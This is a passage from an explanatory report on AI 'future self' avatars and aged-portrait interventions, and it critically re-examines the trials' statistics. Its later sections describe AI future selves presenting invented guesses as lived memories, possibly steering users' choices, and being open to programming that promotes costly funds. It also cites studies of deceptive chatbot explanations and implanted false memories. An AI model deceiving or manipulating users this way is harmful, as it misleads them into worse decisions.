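Fear could also lead people either to save or to spend. Marques and colleagues suggest that thoughts of illness and death might push people to save, but that the bad mood might instead make them want something pleasant immediately. People might also respond to an aged face by spending money on looking younger rather than saving for retirement. Omnicuris (2026), a medical education site, describes an analysis of reactions to an ageing filter on TikTok. Half of the responses expressed deep anxiety about future appearance, and 14% of creators went on to promote treatments such as skincare or cosmetic injections. People who post such videos aren't typical, and some may have been selling something.

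A more cheerful portrait may avoid some of these reactions. In a study reported in UConn Today's *Study Finds Positive Aging Videos Affected Women’s Views of Getting Older* (2026), women watched videos of other women either praising ageing or talking about travel. The videos praising ageing improved their views of getting older. The study used videos of strangers and measured attitudes, so it does not show that a happier aged face would change a financial choice. In FutureU, students felt better about their future for months without behaving differently. Ganschow and colleagues warn that pleasant fantasies can make success seem easy and effort unnecessary, although valence had no clear effect in their data.

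Trials may also underestimate bad reactions because of who takes part. Ganschow's team excluded people with mental disorders because thinking about the future might harm those with anxiety or depression. In FutureU, the ten students who missed the first weekly questionnaire had felt worse about their future at the start than the others (5.7 compared with 6.8 on a nine-point scale). Van Gelder and colleagues reported no adverse events. That is reassuring for student volunteers, but a bank or insurer that sent aged portraits to all its customers would reach many people the trials left out.

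### Middle-aged and older people

Most participants in this research have been students, for whom retirement is more than 40 years away. Yeung, Chung and Chan included older workers in *Activating and Strengthening Connection to Future Selves Boosts Retirement Preparation* (2026). They randomly assigned 235 young and middle-aged working adults to see a current photograph of themselves, see an aged one, or see an aged one and then keep a five-day diary about how to improve their future self's well-being.

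Overall, the three groups did not differ significantly. But six months later, middle-aged people who had kept the diary reported more financial and psychological planning for retirement than either the control group or young people who had kept the diary. The experiment had no group that kept the diary without seeing an aged face, so the writing may have mattered more than the photograph. When there is no overall effect, a result in one subgroup is also more likely than most to be due to chance, so this finding is less firm than the paper's title suggests.

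The effect may be smaller for people already in their sixties or seventies. In the 2016 American survey, the oldest people already felt the most continuity with their future self, so a portrait has less room to raise it. They also face different decisions, such as how fast to spend their savings in retirement. Feeling closer to a future self could lead someone who is already too frugal to spend even less.

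Reactions may also vary more among older people. In a conference poster, *Growing Older, Feeling Younger*, Schryer and Decena (2018) reported showing adults aged 60 to 80 positive or negative portrayals of ageing. After seeing negative portrayals, participants in better health felt older if they were anxious about ageing and younger if they were less anxious. The portrayals were not aged images of the participants, and the researchers did not measure choices. But the findings are a reason to test such images on older people before assuming that they respond as students do.

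### People with little money to spare

Seeing an aged avatar can make someone want to save, but it doesn't increase their income. When Sims and colleagues showed aged avatars to community college students, the avatars had no effect on near-term financial planning, which may be more urgent for a student who is short of money.

An aged portrait could lead people with expensive debt to save more and still leave them worse off. Suppose someone has $100 to spare and owes more than that on a credit card at 20% interest. If she puts the $100 into a pension that grows by 4%, she gains $4 in a year but pays $20 in card interest she could have avoided, so she ends up $16 poorer. A large enough contribution from her employer could make the pension the better choice, but she couldn't tell from an aged face which case applies. The 2009 studies found no link between feeling similar to the future self and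 having less debt, so she can't rely on a stronger connection to make her pay off the card.

### How well supported is each condition?

The table rates the evidence for each condition. "Tested" means researchers measured the result directly, and "inferred" means the result follows from indirect evidence or reasoning.

| Condition | Likely result | Main evidence | Tested or inferred | Confidence |
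|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months have passed since the last contact | Most of the gain in vividness and connectedness is gone | van Gelder and colleagues, 321 students | Tested | Fairly high for students |
| The aim is to change everyday behaviour | No large change | van Gelder and colleagues | Tested | Moderate |
| The decision comes days after the image | Weaker effect than on an immediate decision | Comparison of different studies | Inferred | Moderate |
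| People already do a guided imagination exercise | An aged avatar adds little | Ganschow and colleagues, 90 men | Tested | Low to moderate |
| People feel more similar to their future self | Less follow-through on personal goals | Ganschow and colleagues | Tested once, not predicted | Low |
| The reminder of old age is general text | Little or no extra saving | Marques and colleagues; Stockdale and Sanders | Tested | Moderate |
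| The viewer fears or dislikes the aged face | Less closeness to the future self, and possibly worse choices | Yeung and Chung | Feelings tested, choices inferred | Moderate for feelings, low for choices |
| The viewer is middle-aged | More planning if a diary follows the photograph | Yeung and colleagues | Tested in a subgroup | Low |
| The viewer is over 60 | Smaller and more varied effect | Survey of continuity by age; Schryer and Decena | Inferred | Low |
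| The viewer has little spare income or costly debt | Less extra saving, which may also be the wrong choice | Sims and colleagues; interest rates | Inferred | Low for the effect on saving, high that saving can be a mistake |

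## What does a talking AI version of the future self add?

None of the older selves in the studies described so far could answer an unexpected question. The aged portraits were silent, the avatars in the addiction study followed a mostly fixed script, and the students in FutureU had to come up with their older self's advice themselves. An AI future self can reply to almost anything, speaking in the first person as someone who has already lived the next few decades. The best-documented example is Future You, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built with several partners. It is unrelated to the Dutch FutureU programme.

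### How a wish becomes a memory

*Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, which let people aged 18 to 30 chat by text with an AI version of themselves at 60. Users first filled in a long questionnaire, giving their name, age, home and the people who mattered most to them, and describing a turning point, a low point and something they were proud of. They then wrote about the career, finances, family and daily life they wanted at 60. They also uploaded a photograph, and image software added wrinkles and white hair.

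The system then puts the answers into a template that describes the user at 60, and a language model (GPT-3.5 in this version) expands each topic into stories. The team calls the result a "future memory". In their example, a user writes that they would like to teach high school biology in Boston and are excited about helping children learn about the natural world. The model uses this to invent a retired teacher's memories of a rewarding career, including helping a struggling student pass the class and taking students to a nature preserve.

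The template introduces every user as "successful" in their chosen career and able to "give definitive advice and life lessons". Someone who hopes to teach will therefore meet a successful teacher, and is unlikely to meet one who left after three years because of the pay. Unlike a real retired teacher, whose advice draws on things that happened, the AI future self bases its advice on the user's hopes, with plausible details added by a language model.

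The chat opens with scripted prompts that make the model introduce itself, tell a story that starts with "when I was your age", and share happy family memories. As safeguards, the team tells users beforehand that they will be talking to a simulation and uses the first prompt to make the model mention that the future may turn out differently. The invented details can still be very specific. In The Wall Street Journal's *AI has shown me my future*, a writer hears from an 80-year-old self about a home in the suburbs and a family trip to Thailand with the grandchildren.

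*Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a second paper on the system, replaced GPT-3.5 with a newer model, Claude 4, and added sound and movement. ElevenLabs, a commercial voice-cloning service, uses a recording of the user's speech to produce a synthetic voice with the same timbre, rhythm and pitch. Another program animates the aged portrait so that its lips and face move with the words. The system makes the face 30 years older, but the paper describes no step that ages the voice, so users may hear their present voice coming from an older face. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025) used nearly the same tools to let people talk to versions of themselves who had taken different paths in life.

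The future memory is a bigger change than the voice or the moving face. An aged portrait shows only how someone might look, whereas a future memory describes which of their choices turned out well. A pension provider could add a line to the template saying that the older self is glad to have started saving at 25. Our pension saver could not distinguish that line from her older self's other memories.

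### What the conversation added to the questionnaire

Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested the text version in a preregistered study. They recruited 400 people and kept 344 after excluding those who failed attention checks or had technical problems. One group completed the life-story questionnaire and then chatted with their AI future self for 10 to 30 minutes. Another completed the questionnaire without chatting, a third chatted with a generic virtual assistant, and the rest only answered the before-and-after surveys. The table shows the average change in each group on seven-point scales.

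| Measure | AI future self (73 people) | Questionnaire only (76) | Generic chatbot (103) | Surveys only (92) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | -0.68 | -0.04 | -0.12 | +0.21 |
| Negative emotion overall | -0.63 | -0.07 | -0.38 | +0.07 |
| Future self-continuity overall | +0.42 | +0.22 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Similarity | +0.58 | +0.13 | +0.03 | -0.06 |
| Vividness | +0.47 | +0.33 | +0.15 | +0.10 |
| Consideration of future consequences | -0.01 | +0.19 | +0.09 | +0.04 |

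Anxiety fell significantly more with the AI future self than with the questionnaire or the surveys alone. The difference between the AI future self and the generic chatbot was borderline (p = .059), and the generic chatbot reduced overall negative emotion by more than half as much as the AI future self did. Some of the improvement in mood may therefore come from chatting with any friendly AI.

Future self-continuity shows a different pattern. The generic chatbot barely changed it, while the questionnaire alone produced about half the gain seen with the AI future self. The remaining 0.20 points are the best estimate of what the portrait and the conversation added. The team reports p = .040 for this difference. However, a test that uses their averages and standard deviations and allows for the groups' unequal variation gives a p-value of about .07, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.02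 to 0.42.

The clearest gain was in how similar users felt to their future selves, where the AI future self did much better than the questionnaire (p = .002). The system deliberately encourages this feeling by having the older self point out goals it shares with the user. But among the 90 men in Ganschow's experiment, those who felt more similar to their future selves were less likely to follow through on a new behaviour. If that result holds up, Future You may be strengthening a feeling that makes people less likely to act. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite the finding and suggest that later versions should target the parts of future self-continuity separately.

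People who talked to their AI future self did not become more likely to consider future consequences, and the team concluded that picturing the future may not be enough to make people pursue their goals. Participants rated their similarity to themselves at 60, but the vividness and positivity questions were about ten years ahead, when a typical participant would be 35.

The group sizes raise another doubt. The two groups that filled in the long questionnaire ended up with 149 people in total, and the other two with 195. If the team assigned people in equal numbers, a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = .01). More people in the questionnaire groups may have given up or run into technical problems, which would leave those groups with more patient people than the others. This is less of a problem for the comparison between the AI future self and the questionnaire alone,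 because both groups had to fill in the questionnaire.

### Text, voice or a moving face

Albrecht and colleagues randomly assigned 92 American adults aged 18 to 40 to four groups of 23. Three groups talked to an AI future self for about seven to ten minutes. One used text, one heard their own cloned voice while looking at a still portrait, and one saw the portrait speak. The control group talked to a generic chatbot with a neutral synthetic voice and a neutral still face. The table shows how much higher each future-self group scored than the control group afterwards, adjusted for starting scores.

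| Outcome | Text | Cloned voice | Animated face and cloned voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future self-continuity overall | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Vividness | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.08 |
| Positivity (valence) | 0.79 | 0.99 | Not significant |

All three formats raised continuity, and no format was reliably better than another. Unlike in the 2024 study, similarity did not rise significantly more in any format than in the control group. The gains were in vividness and, for text and voice, in positivity.

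The control chatbot did not play the user's future self, so it differed from the other three in persona and invented memories as well as in face and voice. The trial therefore can't show which of these differences mattered. The team acknowledges this and recommends comparison chatbots that match each format.

They also conclude that a future-self system doesn't need an expensive animated avatar. This is sensible advice for someone on a budget, since text worked and the extra technology had no proven benefit. But the trial did not show that the formats are equally good, because with 23 people per group it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The animated face could have a useful advantage that the trial missed.

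Participants reported delays in the animated version and lips that did not match the words. They rated it 5.41 for realism and the text version 5.71, a difference well within the range of chance. The animated version was also not rated significantly more realistic than the control chatbot (4.60). A smoother avatar might do better.

The adjusted comparisons showed no significant differences in anxiety, motivation, hope or any other emotional measure, so they don't support the abstract's claim that all three formats improved emotional well-being and motivation compared with the control. The drop in anxiety from the 2024 study therefore did not recur, though such a drop could easily go undetected in groups of 23.

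The more persuasive people found the conversation, the more their continuity rose (r = .39, or about 15% of the variation). Realism (.35) and engagement (.32) had similar correlations. Albrecht and colleagues take this to mean that how compelling a conversation feels matters more than its format. But participants rated the conversation and their future selves at about the same time, and someone who enjoyed the session may have rated both highly. To find out whether persuasiveness causes the gains, researchers would have to randomly assign people to AI future selves that differ in persuasiveness. If persuasiveness does cause them, a company that keeps adjusting its avatar to raise continuity will also tend to make it more persuasive, even if nobody there intends to.

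The team similarly claims that switching the language model from GPT-3.5 to Claude 4 improved results by 40.8%. That figure comes from another language model's scores of conversations with five simulated users. No person compared the two models, so the figure is weak evidence of how real users would respond.

The format seemed to change what people talked about. When an algorithm sorted the messages by topic, 53% of those in the text group fell into a cluster about careers, business and advice. Messages about happiness, meaning and life in the future made up 31% in the animated group and 26% in the voice group, compared with 19% in the text group. The team suggests using text for practical matters such as financial decisions, and voice or video for more personal reflection. The study did not test whether talking about money leads to better financial decisions.

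Neither trial of Future You measured saving, spending, exercise or any other behaviour. News coverage can give a different impression. Sample's article *AI researchers build ‘future self’ chatbot to inspire wise life choices* opens with people who binge on fast food, drink too much and neglect the company pension. Both research papers mention bank customers who were 16% more likely to contribute to a retirement account after seeing their older faces. That figure matches the small, unplanned result on one-time contributions in the Mexican selfie trial, which used portraits that did not talk.

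### Letters from an AI future self

People have long written letters to their future selves, and some psychologists ask them to write the reply as well. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Letters from Future Self*, tested whether a language model could write the reply instead. They recruited 36 South Korean students and recent graduates choosing a career. All 36 described themselves three years ahead and wrote a letter to that future self. Twelve then wrote their own reply, twelve received a letter from an AI future self, and twelve chatted with one by text.

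People who read AI letters were the most satisfied, at 6.4 out of 7, compared with 5.9 for those who wrote their own reply and 5.2 for those who chatted. The three groups showed no detectable difference in their gains in future self-continuity, clarity about career goals or confidence, but with 12 people per group, only very large differences would have been detectable. Across all groups, continuity rose from 5.19 to 5.69 and fell back to 5.33 within a week, while the improvements in goal clarity and career stress lasted better. No group skipped the exercise, so some of the improvement might have happened without it.

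Conversation seemed to weaken the feeling of meeting one's future self. People who received a letter in reply often felt that it came from their real future self, and some read it several times. People who chatted were more likely to describe the AI as a friend or career counsellor. This could be an advantage, since users who see the AI as an adviser may find it easier to disagree with it.

Some of them asked it to predict their future instead. One asked how many years it would take to pass an exam, and the AI replied that two should be enough. When the same person asked whether to do an internship first, it recommended the qualification and began its answer with "From my experience", although it had no experience of either. The researchers had told the model to use its "best guesses and imagination" when the user's profile lacked an answer, and such guesses sound much more authoritative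 when presented as memories. Another user wished the future self would simply say what to do.

The personal tone also encouraged people to open up. One participant told the AI things that were hard to discuss even with parents. Another was comforted by the letter because reassurance from friends had never helped. But someone whose letter closely copied their writing style and values called it "somewhat scary". Jeon and colleagues recommend offering several future selves with different lives, so that users don't mistake one for a prediction.

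### Hearing your own voice and seeing your own face

A clone of the user's voice might make a message more persuasive because it sounds like the user's own thoughts. *InnerSelf* (2025), a paper on a system that talks to users in a deepfake of their voice, cites evidence that people's own voices catch their attention and stir emotion. But many people dislike hearing themselves, a reaction psychologists call voice confrontation.

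*Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested cloned voices on exercise. For a week, ten people heard a daily motivational message in their own cloned voice before doing crunches and sitting against a wall with bent knees for as long as they could. Nine others got neutral instructions. By the end of the week, the voice group had improved by 24 percentage points more than the control group on crunches and 47 points less on the wall exercise, but both differences could have been due to chance. Several people found the messages funny or distracting.

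A third group of nine watched videos in which their own face appeared on a fitter person's body. They improved on crunches by 62 points more than the control group (p = .004, one-tailed), with no reliable difference on the wall exercise. The video group watched a clip before each exercise, while the voice group heard one message for both, so the comparison between them somewhat favors the video. He and colleagues then followed 31 people for four weeks, comparing the videos with no videos. The video group stayed ahead, but its progress slowed after two weeks, and only 15 of the 31 people were still taking part at the end. The voices and videos all represented an ideal self at the user's present age, so an older self that talks about pensions might work differently.

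Faces can cause discomfort too. People often find a nearly human figure creepier than an obviously artificial one, an effect known as the uncanny valley. Liu, Haque and Yumak (2025), in *I don't like my avatar*, showed talking avatars to 22 students and university staff. Each participant saw avatars of themselves, an acquaintance and a stranger, each in a realistic and a cartoon version. Participants rated their own avatars as eerier and less realistic than the stranger's, and the realistic avatars as eerier than the cartoons. Despite the paper's title, they did not rate their own avatars as significantly less likeable.

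One likely reason is that people know their own faces well enough to notice small mistakes that they might miss in a stranger's avatar. Nobody knows exactly what they will look like at 60, so an aged avatar might escape some of this criticism, but Liu and colleagues did not test aged faces.

Eeriness matters for persuasion because it can reduce trust. *Face the Uncanny* (Weisman and Peña, 2021) tested talking heads that introduced people to AI technology, and linked the heads' effect on trust to how uncanny they seemed. According to Albrecht and colleagues, heads with the participant's own face seemed more uncanny than heads with a stranger's face or a voice alone. This may be one reason why the animated avatar in Albrecht and colleagues' study did not clearly outperform text.

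Better technology could make avatars less eerie. *Impact of virtual avatar appearance realism on perceptual interaction experience*, a meta-analysis, found that people rated moderately realistic avatars as eerier than crude or highly realistic ones. But even a highly realistic avatar can be unsettling if its movements don't fit its appearance, as with the mismatched lips in the MIT trial.

### Who builds these systems and who uses them

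Four of the eight authors on the 2024 Future You paper worked at KASIKORN Labs, part of the technology arm of the Thai bank Kasikornbank, as did two of the ten on the 2025 paper. Some of them have also published research on AI-generated instructors for financial education. Hershfield, whose theory the system is based on, co-wrote both papers. These connections give a financial company an early role in the technology and make trials by unconnected researchers more valuable, though they don't show that the results are wrong or that the bank plans to use the system on customers.

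Financial firms have offered simpler versions for years. In 2012, Merrill Edge, Bank of America's online brokerage, launched Face Retirement, a tool that aged customers' photographs. A company that ran a system like Future You would have each customer's voice as well as their face, and would know their low points, their hopes for their family and finances, and everything they told their older self.

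No bank, insurer or pension firm appears to have publicly launched a conversational AI future self by late 2026. The closest recent example is a campaign by Mylo, a British pension-planning service, described in Workplace Journal's *Mylo launches ‘Postcards from tomorrow’ to inspire pension engagement* (2026). People make a digital postcard of the place where they might spend their retirement, and each postcard links to Mylo's planning tools, but there is no older self to talk to. The campaign reached workplace members on 30 December 2025, and 43% of its emails were opened over Christmas, but this does not show whether anyone paid more into a pension.

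## Can an AI future self steer which option a person picks?

Neither trial of Future You recorded a decision, but a later experiment by an overlapping team did. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, which Rachel Poonsiriwong and colleagues released in December 2025, young adults torn between two options talked to an older self who had taken one of them. They moved to that option more often than people who only thought about their decision, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. There is better evidence that talking to two future selves made people change their minds, and that some people came to prefer an option the system had invented.

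### An older self for each option

The team recruited 192 people aged 18 to 28 in the United States through Prolific, a website that finds participants for online studies. Each described a decision for the coming year that they were unsure about, gave two options, A and B, and said which they leaned towards. One person was choosing between medical school and full-time currency trading, and another between law school and starting a family. At the start, 107 people leaned towards A, 77 towards B and 8 towards something else.

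The team then randomly assigned them to five groups:

- **Control (37 people).** They thought about the decision in their usual way and clicked a button when they were ready to go on.
- **Option A (38).** They talked to an older self who had chosen A.
- **Option B (39).** They talked to an older self who had chosen B.
- **Both options (38).** They talked to both older selves, one after the other.
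- **Three options (40).** They also met an older self who had taken a third path, option C, which the system made up from their questionnaire. Someone who was choosing between medicine and engineering and loved teaching might meet a professor of bioengineering.

The avatars had the animated aged face and cloned voice of the newer Future You system, and the conversations lasted about seven to ten minutes in total. Afterwards, everyone stated their preferred option again.

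All of these older selves had done well in life. According to Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?*, the team left out bad outcomes because imagining a negative future can increase distress. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant participants could not use a happy ending to judge which option was better. Someone who met a contented doctor would have met an equally contented engineer had she been in the other group. The conversation could still help in other ways, for example by reminding her how long medical training takes.

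UCLA Anderson Review's *As AI Advances, Tools to Connect to Your Future Self* reports that the researchers deliberately kept the avatars from making suggestions. The research paper is less clear, since it describes the single avatars as "advocating only for" one option. In the scripted opening, the avatar makes no recommendation; it introduces itself and offers to talk about the path it took and how things turned out. If the avatars did only that, any steering came from an invented account of a good life.

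### What people chose afterwards

The table shows the main results. The last column gives two-tailed values recalculated from the group sizes with Fisher's exact test, which the team also used and which suits small counts like these.

| Result | Avatar group | Control group | p in the paper | Two-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to A after meeting A's older self | 7 of 38 (18.4%) | 3 of 37 (8.1%) | .068 | .31 |
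| Moved to B after meeting B's older self | 6 of 39 (15.4%) | 5.3% or 2.7% | .054 | .26 or .11 |
| Moved to A or B after meeting both | 13 of 38 (34.2%) | 4 of 37 (10.8%) | .015 | .026 |
| Chose the invented option C | 8 of 40 (20.0%) | 1 of 37 (2.7%) | .019 | .030 |

According to the abstract, a single avatar "significantly increased" moves to its option. But by the paper's own figures, neither of the results behind this claim reaches the usual .05 threshold, and the results section calls them only marginally significant. The recalculated values give much weaker evidence. The paper's p-values for the last two rows match a one-tailed test, but those for the first two match neither a one-tailed nor a two-tailed test.

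The paper also gives two different figures for the share of the control group that moved to B, 5.3% and 2.7%. The second is probably right, because one person out of 37 is 2.7% and no whole number of people out of 37 gives 5.3%. One person moving to B and three moving to A also add up to the four movers in the third row. Even with the lower figure, the result for option B could easily be due to chance.

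UCLA Anderson Review repeats the claim that people who met one future self were about twice as likely to move to that self's path. For option A, that means seven people moved, compared with three. The 95% interval for the difference is about −5 to +25 percentage points, so the trial can't show that there is a steering effect or rule out a large one. The team would have needed about 170 people per group to reliably detect a true difference of the observed size.

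The results for two and three avatars are stronger. Meeting both older selves raised switching by 23 points (interval 5 to 41), and the third avatar raised the choice of option C by 17 points (interval 4 to 31). But a standard correction for four comparisons would raise the p-values to about .10 and .12, and the paper mentions no preregistered outcomes. Both results need repeating in a larger trial.

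### Did the avatars push people or unsettle them?

Among the people who met both older selves, about 21% moved to A and 13% to B. More people moved to A in this group than in the group that met only A's older self (18%), although the difference was a single person. If a lone avatar pushed people towards its own option, adding an avatar for the other option should have weakened that push. The conversations may instead have unsettled people's decisions in general.

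The team's regression analysis also suggests that some people switched away from the option their happy older self had taken. The analysis estimated how 34 factors, including the type of avatar, affected the odds that someone switched. Its published fit statistics imply that 59 of the 192 participants did. Four or five of these were in the control group and about 13 were in the group that met both older selves, which leaves about 40 switchers in the other three groups. In the two single-avatar groups, 13 people moved to the option their avatar had taken. If nobody in those two groups moved the other way, about 27 of the 40 people in the three-option group must have switched, twice the rate in the group that met both older selves. That is unlikely, because the regression found a similar tendency to switch in all four avatar groups.

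Measuring steering requires counting how many people moved towards the avatar's option and how many moved away from it. The fairest comparison is between the two single-avatar groups, because both talked to one cheerful older self for about the same time and only the option differed. If the avatars steer people, more should choose A in the first group than in the second. The paper compares each group's choices only with the control group's.

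Members of the control group could also move on as soon as they liked, while everyone else spent at least seven minutes discussing their decision. The extra time to think might by itself have changed some minds. Simon van Baal, a decision scientist at the University of Leeds, told Science News that he would have liked the control group to talk to another person, as people usually do when they face a hard choice. Participants who had just talked with a single older self could also have guessed which answer the researchers expected, and giving that answer had no consequences for them.

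A business could still profit from a tool that makes people switch without steering them towards a particular option. Suppose 90% of savers use one pension provider and 10% use a rival. If the rival's AI future self makes a fifth of each provider's savers switch to the other, the rival loses 2% of the market and gains 18%.

### The option the system invented

Poonsiriwong and colleagues find the option C result most striking. They report that people who met the third avatar chose a new path more than seven times as often as the control group, and conclude that AI can expand human choice.

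The comparison favours the avatar because nobody offered the control group a third option. They had to think of one themselves, in a study that had just asked them to describe their decision as a choice between two. The avatar group saw a happy older self present a third option tailored to their interests. A single line of text, such as "Have you thought about teaching bioengineering?", might have worked nearly as well. To show that avatars are good at widening people's choices, a study would have to find that the avatar works better than a line like that.

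Van Baal objects that the new option might match someone's deeper wishes or might lead them down a bad path. Marketing research has found that companies can lure people to worse options because they are new. The trial did not follow people up, so nobody knows which happened. Suggesting a research career could be very useful to a would-be doctor who has never considered one. But a commercial system could suggest its own product instead, and a user who sees it only after describing her hopes may think the suggestion came from her answers.

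An AI future self could also offer a biased set of options without anyone intending it. In preliminary research that the behavioural scientist Adrian Camilleri described to Science News, a chatbot advised imaginary people with higher incomes to dream big and think long term, and those with lower incomes to take fewer risks and aim for short-term stability. Caution is often wise for someone with little money to fall back on. But a future self that follows this pattern could offer two equally able students different careers because of what their families earn, and neither would see the other's options.

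### What the face and voice added

No group received the same suggestions in plain text or from a stranger's avatar, so the trial can't show whether it mattered that the advice seemed to come from the participant's older self. In the earlier trial by Albrecht and colleagues, text raised future self-continuity about as much as a talking face did, but the same may not hold for choices.

Participants said they valued the content of the conversation more than the look of the avatar. On a seven-point scale, they rated its reasoning about achievements and life satisfaction 5.85 on average, its sense of purpose 5.70, its appearance 5.33 and its emotional side 5.01. UCLA Anderson Review reports the same choice rates but different average ratings, with appearance lowest at 5.16. Those ratings may come from a revised version, since the team presented the study at the 2026 Augmented Humans conference.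 In the regression, none of the four ratings predicted who switched, so the qualities participants said they valued may not be the ones that influenced their choices.

Ordinary chatbots can also affect personal decisions. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. This suggests an AI can persuade users without looking or sounding like them, though an avatar of their older self might still be more persuasive.

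### From leaning to acting

The trial measured which option people leaned towards right after the conversation, but did not check whether anyone applied to medical school. People who had switched also reported weaker intentions to follow through. Poonsiriwong and colleagues interpret this as a sign that they had found a better option but had not yet committed to it. Many of them may have later returned to their original preference.

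Advice can seem convincing without changing what people do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants make a donation decision with real consequences after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three conditions. In the life-paths trial, people who found their avatar more persuasive were somewhat more likely to switch (p = .074), but switching may itself have led them to rate the avatar as more persuasive.

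The trial also provides very little evidence on financial or health decisions. Only four of the 192 decisions (2.1%) were financial, fewer than one per group, and six (3.1%) concerned health. Nearly 80% were about education, careers or where to live. Young people who are undecided about their career may be easier to sway than a 60-year-old who has already compared two pensions, or they may be harder to sway because they care more about the answer.

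The team reports that people who started with a stronger sense of agency, meaning a feeling that they control what happens to them, were more willing to change their minds (p = .062). The researchers infer that future selves may work best for people who already feel in charge of their lives. But the same regression also included agency measured after the conversation, and that coefficient was about as large, had the opposite sign and was statistically stronger (p = .014). Together, the two coefficients suggest that people were more likely to have switched if their sense of agency fell during the session. This could mean that the avatars made them feel less in control, or just that changing one's mind is uncomfortable. The evidence for either explanation is weak because the regression had fewer than two switchers per factor, while a common rule of thumb calls for ten.

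### Closeness to the future self does not explain the moves

The life-paths trial measured future self-continuity, on which Hershfield's explanation depends, before and after the session. It rose in every group:

| Group | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.80 | 4.16 | 0.36 |
| Option A | 3.74 | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Option B | 3.93 | 4.25 | 0.32 |
| Both options | 3.80 | 4.31 | 0.51 |
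| Three options | 3.70 | 4.12 | 0.42 |

People who thought about their decision alone gained as much as those who met A's older self and more than those who met B's, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. With fewer than 40 people in most groups, the trial could have been too small to detect a small advantage for the avatars. But future self-continuity did not predict who switched either, whether the team measured it before the session (p = .89) or after (p = .38).

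If the avatars changed people's choices, they probably did it in some other way. As with the knee operation, feeling closer to an older self doesn't show a student which option to take. To choose between medicine and engineering, she needs beliefs about what each life would be like, and the avatars supplied many of them.

### Weighting the future and changing beliefs about it

A simple model makes the difference clearer. Suppose a person saves when

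w × b > c

where b is the benefit she believes her future self will get, c is the cost she believes she will bear now, and w is the weight she gives her future self. A weight of 1 means that she values a dollar for her future self as much as a dollar today, and a weight of 0 means that she doesn't care about her future self at all.

This is the earlier discounting formula with w written in place of 1 / (1 + kD). Our 25-year-old pension saver has a w of 0.2, so the $480 she could have at 65 is worth only $96 to her now, and she spends her $100 rather than saving it.

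There are several ways to change her mind:

- **Raise w.** An aged portrait might make her care a little more about the woman she will be at 65. If w rises from 0.20 to 0.21, the $480 is worth $101 to her and she saves.
- **Raise b.** An AI future self might recall that every $100 grew to $600. With w still at 0.2, that is worth $120 to her.
- **Lower c.** The older self might say that she never missed the money. If giving up $100 now feels like giving up only $90, the original $96 is enough.
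- **Change the options.** The older self might suggest a product she had never heard of, or leave out one that would suit her better.

Hershfield's theory concerns the first of these. Pictures can also change beliefs, as the photoageing apps do, but they can convey only a few crude claims. In conversation, an AI future self can make claims about returns, fees, side effects and regrets, adapt them to the user's doubts and present them as memories.

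Bartels and Urminsky argued in a 2015 paper that to cut their spending, people must both value the future and be actively thinking about the long-term effects of their choices. In their account, feeling connected to the future self helps people value the future. The failed replication makes it less certain that the two parts combine as they proposed, but it is still useful to separate how much people care about the future from what they know or notice about it.

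Other experiments suggest that AI systems can change people's beliefs in conversation, sometimes making them less accurate. MIT Media Lab's *Pat Pataranutaporn*, which lists publications by one of the researchers behind the life-paths trial, includes two such papers from 2025. One reports that deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones. The other reports that people formed more false memories when false information was slipped into chatbot conversations. Neither paper's title mentions future selves. An invented memory from an older self might be even harder to check, because the events in it haven't happened yet.

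This model is an inference from separate lines of research. No experiment has measured w, b and c separately while people talked to an AI future self. The model also treats beliefs as either right or wrong, which suits choosing a pension better than choosing a career. The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang told Science News that in a truly hard choice neither option is better overall, and choosing one is partly a decision about who to be. If Chang is right, an avatar that talks a student into medicine may not have given her any false belief, and we can't measure the harm by comparing her choice with a correct answer, as we often can with an investment fund.

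### Selling the more expensive of two funds

Suppose a woman has $10,000 to invest for 30 years and can choose between two funds that hold the same shares. Both earn 5% a year before fees, but one charges 0.2% a year and the other 1.5%, so her money grows by 4.8% or 3.5% a year. After 30 years she has about $40,800 in the cheaper fund or $28,100 in the more expensive one, a difference of about $12,700.

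The table shows what each fund is worth to her today at different values of w. If a fund is worth less than $10,000 to her, she would rather spend the money.

| Weight on the future self (w) | Cheap fund | Expensive fund | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $8,160 | $5,620 | Spends the money |
| 0.3 | $12,240 | $8,430 | Buys the cheap fund |
| 0.4 | $16,320 | $11,240 | Buys the cheap fund |

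The cheap fund is ahead in every row, and its lead grows from $2,540 to $3,810 to $5,080 as w rises. If the woman knows about both funds and understands the fees, caring more about her future self can never lead her to choose the expensive one. A silent aged portrait that works as Hershfield proposed would make her more likely to invest and give her more reason to choose the cheap fund.

To make her prefer the expensive fund, a seller has to convince her that it will earn more than 6.3% a year before fees, against 5% for the other. An AI future self could tell her this directly. Or, without mentioning returns, it could say that it chose that fund at her age, slept well through every market crash and now has a house by the sea. Each detail raises b for the expensive fund, and she has no past performance to compare it with. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the researchers acknowledge the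 risk that someone could program a future self to promote specific investments.

The last row shows that if the expensive fund were the only one she saw, she would buy it at a weight of 0.4, where it is worth $11,240 to her, but not at 0.3. A provider that sells only expensive funds could therefore gain her as a customer by showing her an honest aged portrait and stating its fees correctly, without mentioning that cheaper funds exist. Whether this hurts her depends on what she would have done otherwise. Even the expensive fund may be an improvement if she would have spent the money on things she later regretted, but if she would have found the cheap fund a month later, she has lost $12,700.

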